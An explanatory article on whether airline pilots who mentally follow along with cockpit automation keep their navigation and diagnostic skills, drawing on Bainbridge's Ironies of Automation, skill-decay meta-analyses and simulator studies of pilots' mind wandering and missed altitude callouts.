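# Does following along with cockpit automation keep pilots' thinking skills sharp?

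## What co-flying means and what it is supposed to protect

Co-flying, or co-following, means keeping up mentally with an automated system while it does the work. The idea matters most for airline pilots, who spend most of each flight supervising equipment that steers and navigates the aircraft and checks for faults. Pilots still have to take over when that equipment fails, and by then they may not have done the same work themselves for a long time. Co-flying is meant to preserve the thinking skills they need to fly without automation by having them work through the flight in their heads. Researchers seldom use the word in their papers, and refer instead to "following along" or "monitoring". Monitoring is the looser term, since a pilot can watch a display without working anything out.

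### One automated flight

Before departure, the crew enters the route into the flight management computer (FMC) as a sequence of waypoints, or fixed points along the way, with their courses, altitudes and speeds. The FMC calculates the bearings, distances, times and fuel. One pilot takes off by hand and usually engages the autopilot soon afterwards. From then on, the autopilot moves the flight controls and the autothrottle sets the engine thrust. The flight director displays the control movements that will keep the aircraft on its path. Pilots can switch off the autopilot and follow these cues by hand, but the flight director still calculates which movements to make.

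During the cruise, the FMC tracks the aircraft's position, detects its arrival at each waypoint, resets the navigation equipment and starts the aircraft towards the next waypoint. A map display shows the aircraft against the planned route. A crew alerting system monitors the aircraft's other systems, displays a message when one fails and, for many failures, lists what to do. Towards the end of the flight, the FMC calculates the top of descent, the point at which the aircraft should start down, and the autopilot can fly the descent and approach. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular for airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), pilots fly manually for only a small portion of total flight time, usually just takeoff and landing.

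Two pilots share the remaining work. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) defines the "pilot flying" as the one controlling the aircraft's path at the time. The "pilot monitoring" watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations from the intended path and steps in if necessary. The term "pilot flying" can mislead a newcomer because, under the FAA's 2022 guidance, that pilot counts as controlling the aircraft whether the automation is on or off. For hours, "flying" may consist of selecting a new altitude on a panel and checking that the aircraft goes there. In that sense both pilots are monitoring, and both could be co-flying.

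Standard procedure is for the crew to check the FMC's work. When the FMC produces a new top of descent, the crew should do their own rough calculation. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every thousand feet, so an aircraft with 30,000 feet to lose should start down about 90 miles out. When the FMC takes up a new course, the crew should check it against the chart.

### Hand-eye skills and cognitive skills

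A pilot flying without automation needs two sorts of skill. One is hand-eye skill, which means scanning the instruments and moving the controls. To hold 10,000 feet and 250 knots without the autopilot, for example, the pilot repeatedly checks the altitude, speed, heading and attitude readings while making small corrections by hand. On the last few miles of an instrument approach, the pilot keeps two needles centred, one for the line of the runway and one for the slope down to it.

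Cognitive flying skills are the thinking that surrounds this. Without the FMC and its map, a pilot navigating by radio beacons has to work out the aircraft's position from the instruments, look up the next step on the chart and set the equipment for it before the aircraft gets there. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist who has tested airline pilots in a simulator, told Inside Science that pilots have to build this mental picture, rely on it and update it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". Diagnosing faults is also a cognitive skill. If one altimeter starts to lag and no warning appears, a pilot has to notice that its reading doesn't match the other instruments, compare it with the other altimeters and decide which to believe.

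The two sorts of skill rarely appear alone. In the FAA's example, a pilot who descends and turns by hand to join the approach path is also combining speed, height, bank and rate of closure to judge when to turn. A botched turn would not by itself show which skill had failed. The FAA's list of cognitive skills includes system monitoring as well as problem solving, calculation and spatial planning. Co-flying plainly gives practice in monitoring, but whether it also exercises the other skills is an open question.

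### Where the idea comes from

A 2017 FAA circular comes close to the term "co-flying". To help crews keep track of what the autopilot is doing, it suggests training them to "stay in the loop by mentally flying the aircraft", even when the autopilot or the other pilot has control. This advice comes first in a list of ways to monitor autopilot modes, which crews often confuse. The modes determine what the autopilot is meant to do at a given moment. The list does not present mental flying as a way to preserve skill. The FAA addressed fading skills in 2022, in guidance it still lists as active, which told airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, in training and on ordinary flights.

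Co-flying could preserve thinking skills better than a complete break from flying, which removes every chance to practice. A pilot in an automated cockpit still has instruments and charts to work with, and the automation frees up time to think. If pilots used that time to follow the flight, every trip would double as a training session, without extra fuel or simulator hours.

### Bainbridge's argument

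The classic reason to doubt that supervisors stay sharp comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial processes such as chemical plants and power stations but includes some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts from the point that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong.

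Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use, especially the judgement of how much to move a control and when. Bainbridge concluded that a once-experienced operator may be inexperienced after a long time spent monitoring. Such an operator can make the process swing around its target, and then have trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy corrections.

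Diagnosis requires knowing how the process behaves, and Bainbridge gave two reasons why monitoring would weaken that knowledge. First, people retrieve knowledge efficiently from long-term memory only if they use it often. Her example was a school subject that readers had once passed an exam in and not thought about since. Second, this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. Monitoring tends to provide neither the use nor the feedback. Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the situation is unusual, so they need more skill than average at a time when they have less.

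In her five-page argument, Bainbridge reasoned from studies of process operators and from general findings about memory. She reported no experiment of her own and did not measure how much skill people lose while monitoring, or how fast. She worried about both control skills and cognitive skills, but later evidence from pilots has shifted the emphasis to the cognitive ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2014 simulator test by Casner and colleagues as a sign that pilots who rely on automation keep their control skills better than their cognitive ones.

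She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, where that was impossible, practise in a simulator. She did not propose closer watching as the cure, and had strong doubts about it. She noted that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and that the traditional fix of having operators keep a log fails because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

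### Atrophy and the things it resembles

Bainbridge also separated long-term knowledge from what she called working storage, the operator's current sense of what the process is doing and what it will do next. This sense takes time to build, and she described operators of manually controlled plants who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Later writers often treat the two as one. For example, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a paper about people who supervise AI software, restates the irony as a decline in both the operator's skills and awareness.

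The distinction matters because an observer can't tell several of the failings apart. Suppose the captain's altimeter lags during a descent, no alert sounds, and the aircraft drops below its assigned altitude.

One explanation is complacency. The equipment has worked on every previous flight, so the captain has stopped checking it and never glances at the other altimeters. Another is automation bias, which means giving the system's output more weight than it deserves. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) reports that, after autopilots were introduced, accident analyses found pilots accepting the output blindly or failing to act until the system prompted them. A captain with this bias might see two altimeters disagree and assume that all is well because no warning has appeared. Or the captain may have momentarily lost awareness because their mind was elsewhere, and need a minute to work out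 where the aircraft is and what it should be doing.

In each of these cases the captain may still have the skill. Skill atrophy means the skill has faded through lack of use. Such a captain looks at the altimeters and knows the state of the flight, but cannot work out which reading is wrong, or takes far longer than they once would have.

Testing a fully alert pilot with the automation off, after a few minutes to catch up with the situation, separates skill atrophy from complacency, automation bias and lost awareness. The pilot has no automated output to trust, and the preparation restores awareness. If the deficit remains, atrophy is a serious possibility, though the pilot may never have mastered the skill. Bainbridge anticipated this problem when she remarked that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

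Real emergencies seldom meet the conditions of the test. The FAA reports that accident and incident records show a pattern of manual flying errors during abnormal events, and it links these errors to deficient cognitive skills. But a crew that has just lost its autopilot without warning is startled, short of time and perhaps also out of practice, and it is hard to tell from an accident record which of these led to the errors.

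Co-flying could also help with one of these problems but not another. A pilot who has kept up with the flight will know where the aircraft is when the automation drops out, which is the benefit the FAA had in mind in 2017. But the same pilot may still have lost the ability to navigate or diagnose problems unaided.

### The chain that has to hold

Co-flying preserves cognitive skill only if three conditions hold. The pilot must attend to the automation, doing so must exercise the skill the pilot would need without it, and this exercise must happen often enough to stop the skill from decaying. Later sections examine whether these conditions hold.

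Attention is the most visible link in the chain and the easiest to mistake for the whole chain. If pilots whose minds wander navigate badly, it may be because following along protects skill, but it could equally be because some people concentrate poorly in every setting, including the test. And if pilots don't follow along, their lost skill doesn't show what following along attentively would have done for them.

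Whether paying attention exercises a pilot's thinking skills depends on what the pilot does while paying attention. Bainbridge's two conditions, use and feedback, give a rough standard. A pilot who works out the next heading before the aircraft turns, then checks it against the actual heading, has retrieved the knowledge and learned whether it was right. A pilot who attentively watches the turn on the map display and finds it reasonable has only recognised an answer that the FMC supplied. Bainbridge had a related worry about displays, and wondered how much operators would learn about a process if the information was presented so well that they never had to think about it.

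Co-flying will give pilots practice in some skills more often than in others. Every flight has waypoints and a descent, so a diligent co-flyer could practise navigation and estimation on each trip. But on most flights the instruments show nothing puzzling, and then even a pilot who follows along with perfect attention gets no practice in diagnosing faults. This is an example of Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training the people who watch them.

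## How thinking skills fade without use

The faster a skill fades, the more often a pilot would have to practice it by co-flying. Psychologists have studied how skills fade for more than a century, usually by teaching people a task and testing them again after a period without practice.

### Four months away from the simulator

In the classic experiment on pilots' skills, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) used an aircraft simulator to train two groups in instrument flying, which means controlling and navigating the aircraft by instruments without looking outside. One group received twice as much training as the other. Both groups then went four months without practice before a retest. That was a long gap for the time, since most early studies waited only days or weeks, according to Tatel (2023) in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*.

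The retest covered control, which meant keeping the aircraft's flight parameters where they should be, and procedures, which meant remembering and carrying out separate actions in order. After four months, the trainees had lost enough of the procedures to matter in practice. Their control had declined by a statistically significant amount on only some measures, and never by enough to matter in practice.

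The clearest loss was in remembering procedures, though later accounts often treat the finding as one about cognitive skills in general, including estimation, keeping track of position and recognising faults. A pilot who forgets the order of the steps may still be able to work out where to start descending. There is some separate evidence for a wider loss. Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, singled out calculation and estimation as especially vulnerable in flight planning. Factual knowledge fades too. Private pilots averaged 70.5 percent on questions from the knowledge test they had once passed, while the national average for test-takers was 85 percent.

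### How researchers measure the loss

The time between the end of training and the retest is called the retention interval. To compare losses on tasks with different scoring systems, researchers convert them to a standardised effect size, *d*:

*d* = (average score at retest − average score at end of training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose pilots finish training able to complete an average of 45 of the 50 steps in a navigation procedure, with a standard deviation of 5. Four months later they average 40, with the same spread. Then *d* = (40 − 45) ÷ 5 = −1. The minus sign means skill has declined. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

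If the scores follow a bell curve, a loss of this size would take an average pilot down to what was the 16th percentile at the end of training. In Tatel's example, someone who started at the 90th percentile would drop to about the 61st.

Because *d* depends on how much people's scores vary, it doesn't measure the share of a skill they have lost. The pilots in the example forgot five steps out of 50. If their scores had varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.5, the same loss would have given a *d* of −2. The statistic also doesn't measure how much the loss matters in the cockpit, where forgetting one step might be trivial and forgetting another might send the aircraft towards the wrong beacon.

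### Cognitive and physical tasks compared

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) used this measure in a meta-analysis, which averages the findings of many studies and gives the larger ones more weight. It combined 178 results covering 8,719 people, and included only studies in which people neither used nor practised the skill between training and the later test.

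The average loss was *d* = −0.95. People tested within a day had lost nothing, while those tested after more than a year had an average *d* of −1.27. The loss did not grow steadily in between, averaging −1.01 after one to seven days but only −0.65 after roughly one to three months. People are unlikely to recover a skill by neglecting it for longer, so this difference probably arose because researchers used different tasks at different intervals. The long-term figures are also uncertain because only three results came from beyond a year, while half came from the first week.

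The average loss was −0.75 for physical tasks, which require strength, endurance or coordination, and −1.15 for cognitive tasks, which involve mental operations, problem solving or decisions. The 1971 experiment found a difference in the same direction, but part of the gap here may come from how researchers scored the tasks. People lost much less on tasks scored for speed (−0.32) than on those scored for accuracy (−1.00), and speed scores made up 19 of the 69 physical results but only 14 of the 109 cognitive ones. Also, 83 of the cognitive results came from artificial laboratory tasks, which may be a poor guide to navigating an aircraft.

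Contrary to Mengelkoch and his co-authors, Arthur and colleagues found that skills decayed less on tasks with a fixed sequence of steps (−0.71), such as preflight checks, than on continuous tasks (−1.04), such as tracking a target. Arthur and colleagues suspected that this result came from how they had classified the tasks. They had counted problem solving as continuous, and 85 of the 120 continuous results came from cognitive tasks.

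A later meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (2013), summarised by Tatel, is a useful check on the 1998 one because the two share only eight articles. It covered work-related tasks over intervals of no more than 180 days. Performance fell by 0.35 on mainly cognitive tasks and rose by 0.23 on mainly physical ones. This time, fixed sequences decayed slightly more than continuous tasks. In both meta-analyses, cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones, but the size of the loss differed.

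Tatel's own meta-analysis is much larger, with 1,352 results from 457 sources. It covers procedural skills that involve movement, from putting a golf ball to inserting a breathing tube, and leaves out purely mental tasks. Without regular practice, *d* fell by about 0.08 a month on measures of accuracy and about 0.06 a month on measures of speed. For accuracy, the fitted line puts *d* at −0.72 after six months and −1.18 after a year. At these rates, people would lose all their gains from training after one to two and a half years. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which Tatel wrote with the psychologist Phillip Ackerman, draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports.

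These figures suggest that hand-eye skills can hold up well over four months and still deteriorate badly over a year or two. But because Tatel excluded purely mental tasks, the figures can't show whether cognitive skills fade faster than hand-eye skills.

Tatel tried to repeat the 1998 analysis using only skills with a movement component and only studies published by 1998. For intervals of up to a week, accuracy changed by just −0.13, compared with the −1.01 that Arthur and colleagues had found for roughly the same period. This indirectly suggests that the purely mental tasks in the earlier analysis may have accounted for much of its rapid early loss. However, Tatel's search also found different studies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving those tasks out.

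### Why procedures may fade faster than movements

When a pilot holds altitude by hand, the altimeter shows within moments whether each small correction worked, and the pilot uses that reading to make the next one. An hour of training can therefore contain hundreds of repetitions. With enough repetition, the skill becomes automatic, meaning the pilot makes the movements quickly and with little deliberate recall.

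A pilot navigating by radio beacon has to remember to look up the next beacon, tune the radio to it and set the new course. Often nothing on the instrument panel will prompt a pilot who forgets, and each step comes up only once per leg. Estimates also depend on recall, since good arithmetic won't help a pilot who has forgotten the rule of thumb for where to start descending. Bainbridge expected this kind of knowledge to fade without frequent use.

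Some of the difference may still come from the tests. A rusty pilot who drifts off altitude at the start of a ten-minute exercise can settle down and still earn a good average, but a pilot who leaves out a step can't make up for it. Tatel suggests that continuous skills may only appear to last better because people relearn them during the retest. When automation has just failed, a pilot's performance in those first rusty moments could matter most.

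A skill can also look weaker when it is tested under different conditions from those in training. In the analysis by Arthur and colleagues, people lost far more when the retest conditions differed from the training (−2.07) than when they matched (−0.94). Only four results came from changed conditions, so the size of the gap is unreliable. Still, a pilot who learned radio navigation in a small training aircraft and next needs it in an airliner faces this kind of change.

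### How well the pilot learned the skill

Overlearning means continuing to practise a skill after reaching a set standard. If a trainee needs ten attempts to complete a checklist without a mistake, five more attempts amount to 50 percent overlearning. Overlearning might help by making the skill more automatic, or by giving the trainee more feedback and confidence.

The evidence on how much overlearning helps retention is mixed. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell, Willis and Copper found a moderate benefit, with a *d* of 0.63 (positive values mean that people who overlearned retained more). Arthur and colleagues found almost no benefit, but only 30 of their 178 results included information about overlearning, and the amount of overlearning varied little.

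Overlearning, or practice beyond mastery, is also hard to define. Researchers have defined mastery as one, two or three attempts without an error, yet people keep getting faster and more fluent long after they stop making mistakes. What researchers call overlearning may therefore be ordinary learning that is still under way. Tatel doubts that most training takes people far enough to make a skill automatic.

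Even a lot of extra practice may only delay the loss. In an early experiment, 465 male undergraduates practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight. The group that trained longer performed better at first, but after two years without practice the two groups did equally well.

How long pilots keep a skill therefore depends on how well they learned it, as well as on how long they go without practice. A captain who navigated by radio beacons for years before moving to an FMC may have a lot of skill to draw on. A younger colleague who practised the same procedures just enough to pass a test starts with less skill and may lose it sooner. Later researchers concluded from the 1971 experiment that pilots need to learn hand-eye skills well and then practise them occasionally, but need to practise cognitive skills more often, however well they learned them.

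### How long pilots may go without practice

US licensing rules allow longer gaps in visual flying than in instrument flying. A private pilot flying alone in good visibility needs only a review with an instructor every 24 calendar months, and so can go almost two years without flying. To carry passengers, the pilot must also have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. To fly under instrument rules, which allow flight in cloud, a pilot must have flown six instrument approaches in the previous six calendar months, and in that time also practiced holding patterns and intercepting and tracking courses.

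The shorter six-month limit for instrument flying is consistent with procedures fading faster than control, because instrument flying requires pilots to recall more steps and to work out their position without seeing the ground. But the limit doesn't prove this, since regulators have good reason to be stricter about flying in cloud anyway. Six months also hasn't been proven to be a safe interval. In the 1971 experiment, trainees had lost a practically important amount of procedural skill after four months, although a licensed pilot with years of experience might retain more.

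The rules also credit pilots for what they have done, regardless of how much thinking it took. An approach flown by satellite navigation with a moving map counts towards the six required, just as one flown by radio beacon does. A pilot can therefore meet the requirement with very little practice at tracking position unaided.

### When only part of a skill goes unused

The same thing can happen to airline pilots on a larger scale. They have their own recency rules and recurrent training, and many fly every week. In the decay experiments, participants stopped practicing altogether, so each skill had a clear date of last use. An airline pilot may have landed by hand yesterday and checked a chart this morning, but last navigated without a map display several years ago. Total flying hours would not show how long each skill had gone unused.

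Regular flying might slow the decay of unused thinking skills, since they rely on the same instruments, charts and vocabulary as the skills pilots still use. Tatel found that occasional chances to perform a skill slowed the loss of accuracy by about 0.06 a month, with no clear benefit for speed. But participants in the studies behind this finding could perform the skill itself, and sometimes the chance was just an earlier retest. They were more like airline pilots who occasionally switch off the map than pilots who never do.

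This research also doesn't show whether co-flying slows the loss of cognitive skills. Arthur and colleagues considered whether these skills would last longer than physical ones because people can rehearse them in their heads, and cited a 1994 meta-analysis in which mental practice helped more with cognitive tasks than with physical ones. But they counted mental rehearsal as practice and excluded any study that included it during the retention interval. Their figure of −1.15 for cognitive tasks is therefore an estimate of the loss when people neither perform a task nor deliberately go over it in their minds. Co-flying might reduce that loss if the pilot works out each step before the FMC takes it, since that would count as rehearsal.

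## Where pilots' attention goes while the automation flies

Pilots can only co-fly if they keep their minds on the flight, and nobody can tell whether they are by watching them. A pilot looking at the map display might be working out when to descend or thinking about something unrelated. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) therefore interrupted airline pilots during simulated flights and asked what they were thinking about. They had already used this method in a 2014 experiment on whether automation gives pilots more time to think ahead.

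### Asking pilots for their thoughts

Psychologists call the method a thought probe. An experimenter sits behind the pilots and, about every two minutes, asks one of them to categorize their current thought. In the 2014 experiment, the pilot answered "1" for the task at hand, such as typing an entry into the FMC, and "2" for anything else about the flight, such as which approach they might get later. They answered "3" for something unrelated, such as a holiday, which researchers call task-unrelated thought or mind wandering.

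Pilots can say what they're thinking about without taking their hands off the controls, and in other studies people's answers have matched physiological signs of mind wandering fairly well. But pilots may not want to admit to a NASA researcher that they were thinking about something other than the flight, and people don't always notice that their minds have wandered. When Schooler and two colleagues had people read passages of *War and Peace*, the readers' minds often wandered without them realising it.

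The probe also records only the topic of a thought, so a pilot calculating the next heading and one idly watching the turn could both answer "1". Probes can therefore identify pilots who aren't co-flying but can't confirm that the others are.

### Time to think ahead

In the 2014 experiment, 18 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged about 11,000 flying hours, each flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a NASA simulator. The route had six waypoints, and the aircraft had to cross one at 16,000 feet and a later one at 6,000 feet and 250 knots.

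The automation steered between waypoints throughout, but pilots could choose how much of the descent to hand over. At the higher level, the flight management computer (FMC) calculated where to start the descent and managed the speed. At the lower level, pilots estimated the starting point themselves and set each altitude and speed on a panel, so they practiced some of the planning that co-flying is meant to preserve.

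When the FMC planned the descent, 56 percent of the pilots' answers were about the wider flight and 27 percent were about the task at hand. When the pilots planned it themselves, those figures were 29 percent and 50 percent. Pilots seemed to use some of the time they gained from the automation to think ahead. Their minds wandered about equally often in both cases, in 18 percent of answers when the FMC planned the descent and 21 percent when they planned it themselves.

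Mind wandering depended more on how the flight was going. It accounted for 21 percent of answers when pilots were on track to meet an altitude or speed requirement, but 7 percent when they were about to miss one. The share was 25 percent when neither pilot was operating the automation and 2 percent when one was.

The comparison between levels of automation is weak because the pilots chose which level to use. They mostly chose the higher one, so only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower one. Pilots also tend to choose the lower level when they expect controllers to change the plan or the wind to shift, and those conditions could themselves keep a pilot's mind on the immediate task. Another weakness is that "thinking ahead" included thinking about what to enter next into the flight management computer (FMC), which is poor preparation for flying without one.

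### Missed altitude calls

In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light that they didn't notice the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by giving one pilot the job of monitoring, which includes calling out when the aircraft is climbing or descending to an assigned altitude. Airline training departments treat these callouts as a sign of how well a pilot is monitoring overall.

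Casner and Schooler (2015) tested 16 pilots on the callouts. Each was the pilot monitoring for two arrivals, one with the automation at its highest level and one that the other pilot flew entirely by hand. They also monitored one approach, in which a controller gave them altitudes one at a time, and were the pilot flying for two more arrivals. The segments lasted about 16 minutes on average. A pilot working for the researchers sat in the other seat and did as asked but never volunteered help.

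The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent, and only one made every call. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours and knew an experimenter was sitting behind them. But the count may overstate how often they lost track of the aircraft, since a pilot who noticed the altitude but forgot to announce it would also have missed the callout.

Overall, the monitoring pilots' minds were wandering at 36 percent of the probes, and the rate did not differ significantly between flights where the other pilot used automation and flights where the other pilot flew by hand. But at the highest level of automation, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 41 percent of the time when monitoring and only 21 percent when they were the pilot flying, even though both pilots were mostly watching a computer and spent similar amounts of time talking or operating equipment. Being responsible for the aircraft's path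 may help hold a pilot's attention even when the automation is flying.

In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), 16 people supervised an autopilot as it steered around obstacles, for 45 minutes at each of two levels of reliability. Their unrelated thoughts were not significantly linked to the autopilot's reliability, so the study found no evidence that making automation less reliable keeps people's attention on it.

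### Diligence, distraction and daydreaming

Casner and Schooler blame monitoring failures on diligence, distraction and daydreaming, but their own data support only the last two.

The evidence is clearest for distraction. Pilots made 82 percent of callouts when they had nothing else to do, but only 42 percent when they were talking or operating equipment at the time a callout was due. Many of these interruptions were part of the job, such as answering air traffic control, and pilots didn't seem to time their other tasks to avoid the callouts.

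Daydreaming had different effects in different phases of flight. During arrivals, pilots had made 91 percent of callouts if they were thinking about the flight at the next probe, and 68 percent if their minds were elsewhere. During the approach, they had made 70 percent if they were thinking about the flight and 92 percent if their minds were elsewhere. Casner and Schooler's explanation is that altitudes follow one another closely on an arrival, whereas on an approach the crew has to wait for the controller's next instruction, and pilots can let their minds wander in the gaps.

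Pilots may have timed their daydreams to fall between callouts, but the evidence is weak. In the approach phase, 84 percent of unrelated thoughts came in those gaps, but so did 74 percent of all probes, so random mind-wandering would have produced a similar result. The probe after a callout could also come as much as two minutes later, when the pilot might have been thinking about something new.

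Pilots did not do significantly worse on the last callout of a segment than on the first, and the researchers attributed none of the 35 misses to exhaustion. Schooler acknowledged in UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?* that they had expected a decline and hadn't seen one. The argument that even conscientious pilots miss more over time, because steady watching tires them, therefore rests on earlier laboratory studies. Those studies usually find most of the decline within the first 15 minutes, but a 16-minute segment still can't rule out exhaustion over several hours of cruise.

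Even when pilots reported thinking about the flight, they had failed to make 15 percent of the callouts due just before the report. The researchers could not explain about a third of all missed callouts.

### Why watching is hard

Psychologists began studying the problem during the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators were missing submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his experiment, in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

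One explanation is that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment in which 64 students inspected images of factory parts for 50 minutes. One part in 20 was faulty. Half the students pressed a key only for faulty parts, and the other half pressed it only for good parts. Another research group had designed the second routine to make people respond mindlessly.

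Both groups detected fewer faults over time, though the decline was smaller with the supposedly mindless routine. Students rated the two versions equally demanding, and far more demanding than sorting cards. Grier and colleagues concluded that watching takes hard mental effort, which people eventually run short of. But students rated the workload only once, at the end, and repeatedly returning a bored mind to a dull task may also be tiring. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) points out that exhaustion also doesn't easily explain why people recover so fast after a short break.

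The opposite explanation, underload, is that the task is so monotonous that people stop engaging with it and respond out of habit. Mind-wandering accounts add that people turn their attention to their own thoughts. In one version, from Thomson, Besner and Smilek, mental resources stay constant but people lose control over where they direct them, and their thoughts return to wandering, their natural state. In another version, people choose, often unconsciously, whether to pay attention. They compare the value of watching with the value of thinking about something else, and choose the latter when nothing ever happens.

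Researchers also disagree about what declines. Someone may miss a signal because it has become harder to perceive, because they want to be surer before reporting it, or because their attention has lapsed completely. Thomson and his co-authors argued in 2016 that perception does not always decline. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, accused them of misinterpreting earlier studies and relying on an unconventional task. More recent evidence tends to support Thomson's view. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which lapses and greater caution predicted the decline in performance more reliably than weaker perception.

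The lapses may not matter much in practice. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* estimated that lapses became more frequent during a monitoring task that required thought, but that they had only modest effects on people's responses.

Casner and Schooler's pilots seem more likely to have let their minds wander by choice than from exhaustion or slowly growing boredom. Their minds wandered at least as much at the start of a segment, before the aircraft had begun to descend, as later. Unlike laboratory volunteers, experienced pilots don't have to learn how rarely anything happens. Still, in *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude from a collection of recent papers that no theory covers all the evidence.

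### What training and selection could change

If monitoring the automation exhausts pilots, airlines could train them until it takes less effort, or select pilots who tire more slowly. Everyone would still tire eventually, so the main remedy would be shorter monitoring periods. Co-flying could make the exhaustion worse, because working out headings and descents takes extra effort.

If pilots have too little to do, more practice at watching probably won't help and might make watching even more automatic. Co-flying could reduce the inattention that makes it hard to keep up, but only if it gave pilots something to think about. Some laboratory evidence suggests that engaging tasks hold attention better. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance declined when mental load was low or high, but not when it was moderate. Another attempt did not reproduce this result.

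In the accounts based on mind wandering, selection and motivation could make more of a difference. Casner and Schooler cite a study in which people with greater working memory capacity, the ability to hold and use information in mind, stayed on task better when they needed to concentrate. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe two studies in which greater motivation or interest reduced both mind wandering and the loss of performance over time, which would be surprising if people had simply run out of mental resources. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that regular feedback and cognitive ability together affected how much performance declined. Pilots on a routine flight get little reward for co-flying attentively and no feedback when they stop.

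None of these studies shows that an airline could train or select pilots who reliably follow along. Casner and Schooler's 2015 experiment showed only that experience and existing training don't prevent lapses. They didn't test whether more careful selection or training would help, and their paper treats that as an open question, although UC Santa Barbara's article on the experiment suggested that people were unlikely to improve however carefully they were selected or trained.

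### Whether steady attention is impossible

Sharpe and Tyndall argue that nobody can sustain perfect attention, however skilled or motivated. They cite evidence that attention rises and falls several times a second, and that the brain networks active during mind wandering also support memory and creative thinking. People also have to remind themselves of their goal from time to time, which briefly takes their attention off the task. Sharpe's studies of lifeguards found that even highly trained ones became markedly worse at spotting drowning swimmers within ten minutes.

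Sharpe and Tyndall say close study shows lapses in attention even in elite soldiers and experienced meditators, who seem to be exceptions. In the University of Chichester's *Human attention has natural limits*, Sharpe said that "the solution isn't training harder or focusing more intensely." Sharpe and Tyndall want machines to do the continuous watching and people to interpret what the machines detect.

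But co-flying doesn't require perfect vigilance, which Sharpe and Tyndall define as absolute, uninterrupted awareness of one's surroundings. On a ten-minute leg, a pilot could daydream for several minutes and still work out the next heading before the turn. The evidence from the soldiers and meditators also suggests that training can extend attention, even if it can't make it continuous. The proposed remedy has a drawback for pilots' skills, because a system that takes over whenever a pilot's attention slips would leave the pilot with less to do. Sharpe and Tyndall recognise that designers would have to balance immediate safety against maintaining skills.

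Their commentary presents no new data and does not appear to have drawn a published reply. The psychologist Peter Hancock had earlier challenged the evidence behind it, suggesting that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of laboratory studies, in which researchers make people keep a pointless watch they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that attention also declines in realistic studies of automated driving and in military monitoring.

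### Eye tracking and brain recordings

Recording pilots' eye movements or brain activity could help researchers study attention without relying on pilots' own reports, but recent work has mostly measured other things. *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences* (2026) tracked pilots' eyes during simulated instrument approaches and notes that experienced pilots generally scan in a more organised way than novices. Eye tracking shows where pilots look, but people whose minds are busy with something else can look straight at an object without taking it in.

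Pupil size and blinking also vary from person to person. According to *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (2026), these differences, along with glare and glasses, may require researchers to calibrate the equipment for each pilot.

Most recordings of pilots' brain activity come from simulators and concern workload, according to *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* (2026). One study it describes used such recordings to classify pilots' mental states as fatigue, high workload, distraction or normal, with 75 percent accuracy. That study included only seven pilots, and the researchers deliberately induced the states.

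One possible signal of a pilot's attention is the P300, a brain response that appears about a third of a second after a person notices something significant. *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is likely* cites laboratory evidence that the P300 weakens when people's minds wander, and that they form poorer memories during these lapses. If the same is true in the cockpit, a daydreaming pilot may learn little from a flight even with the instruments in view. However, *Analysis of P300 Evoked Potentials to Determine Pilot Cognitive States* (2025) says the P300 response to a secondary sound also weakens when pilots fly difficult manoeuvres, so a weak response alone can't show whether a pilot is daydreaming or working hard.

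### Wandering minds and lost skills

Casner and Schooler thought their 2014 experiment almost certainly understated how much pilots' minds wander on real flights. An arrival into New York is short and busy, and the pilots knew that researchers were evaluating them. But the simulator could have made their minds wander more, since nobody gets hurt if a pilot misses an altitude there. Higher stakes may help people stay alert. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people checking mammograms for signs of cancer did not get worse at spotting them over time. Neither experiment with pilots included a real flight or the long cruise, when pilots have the most time to co-fly.

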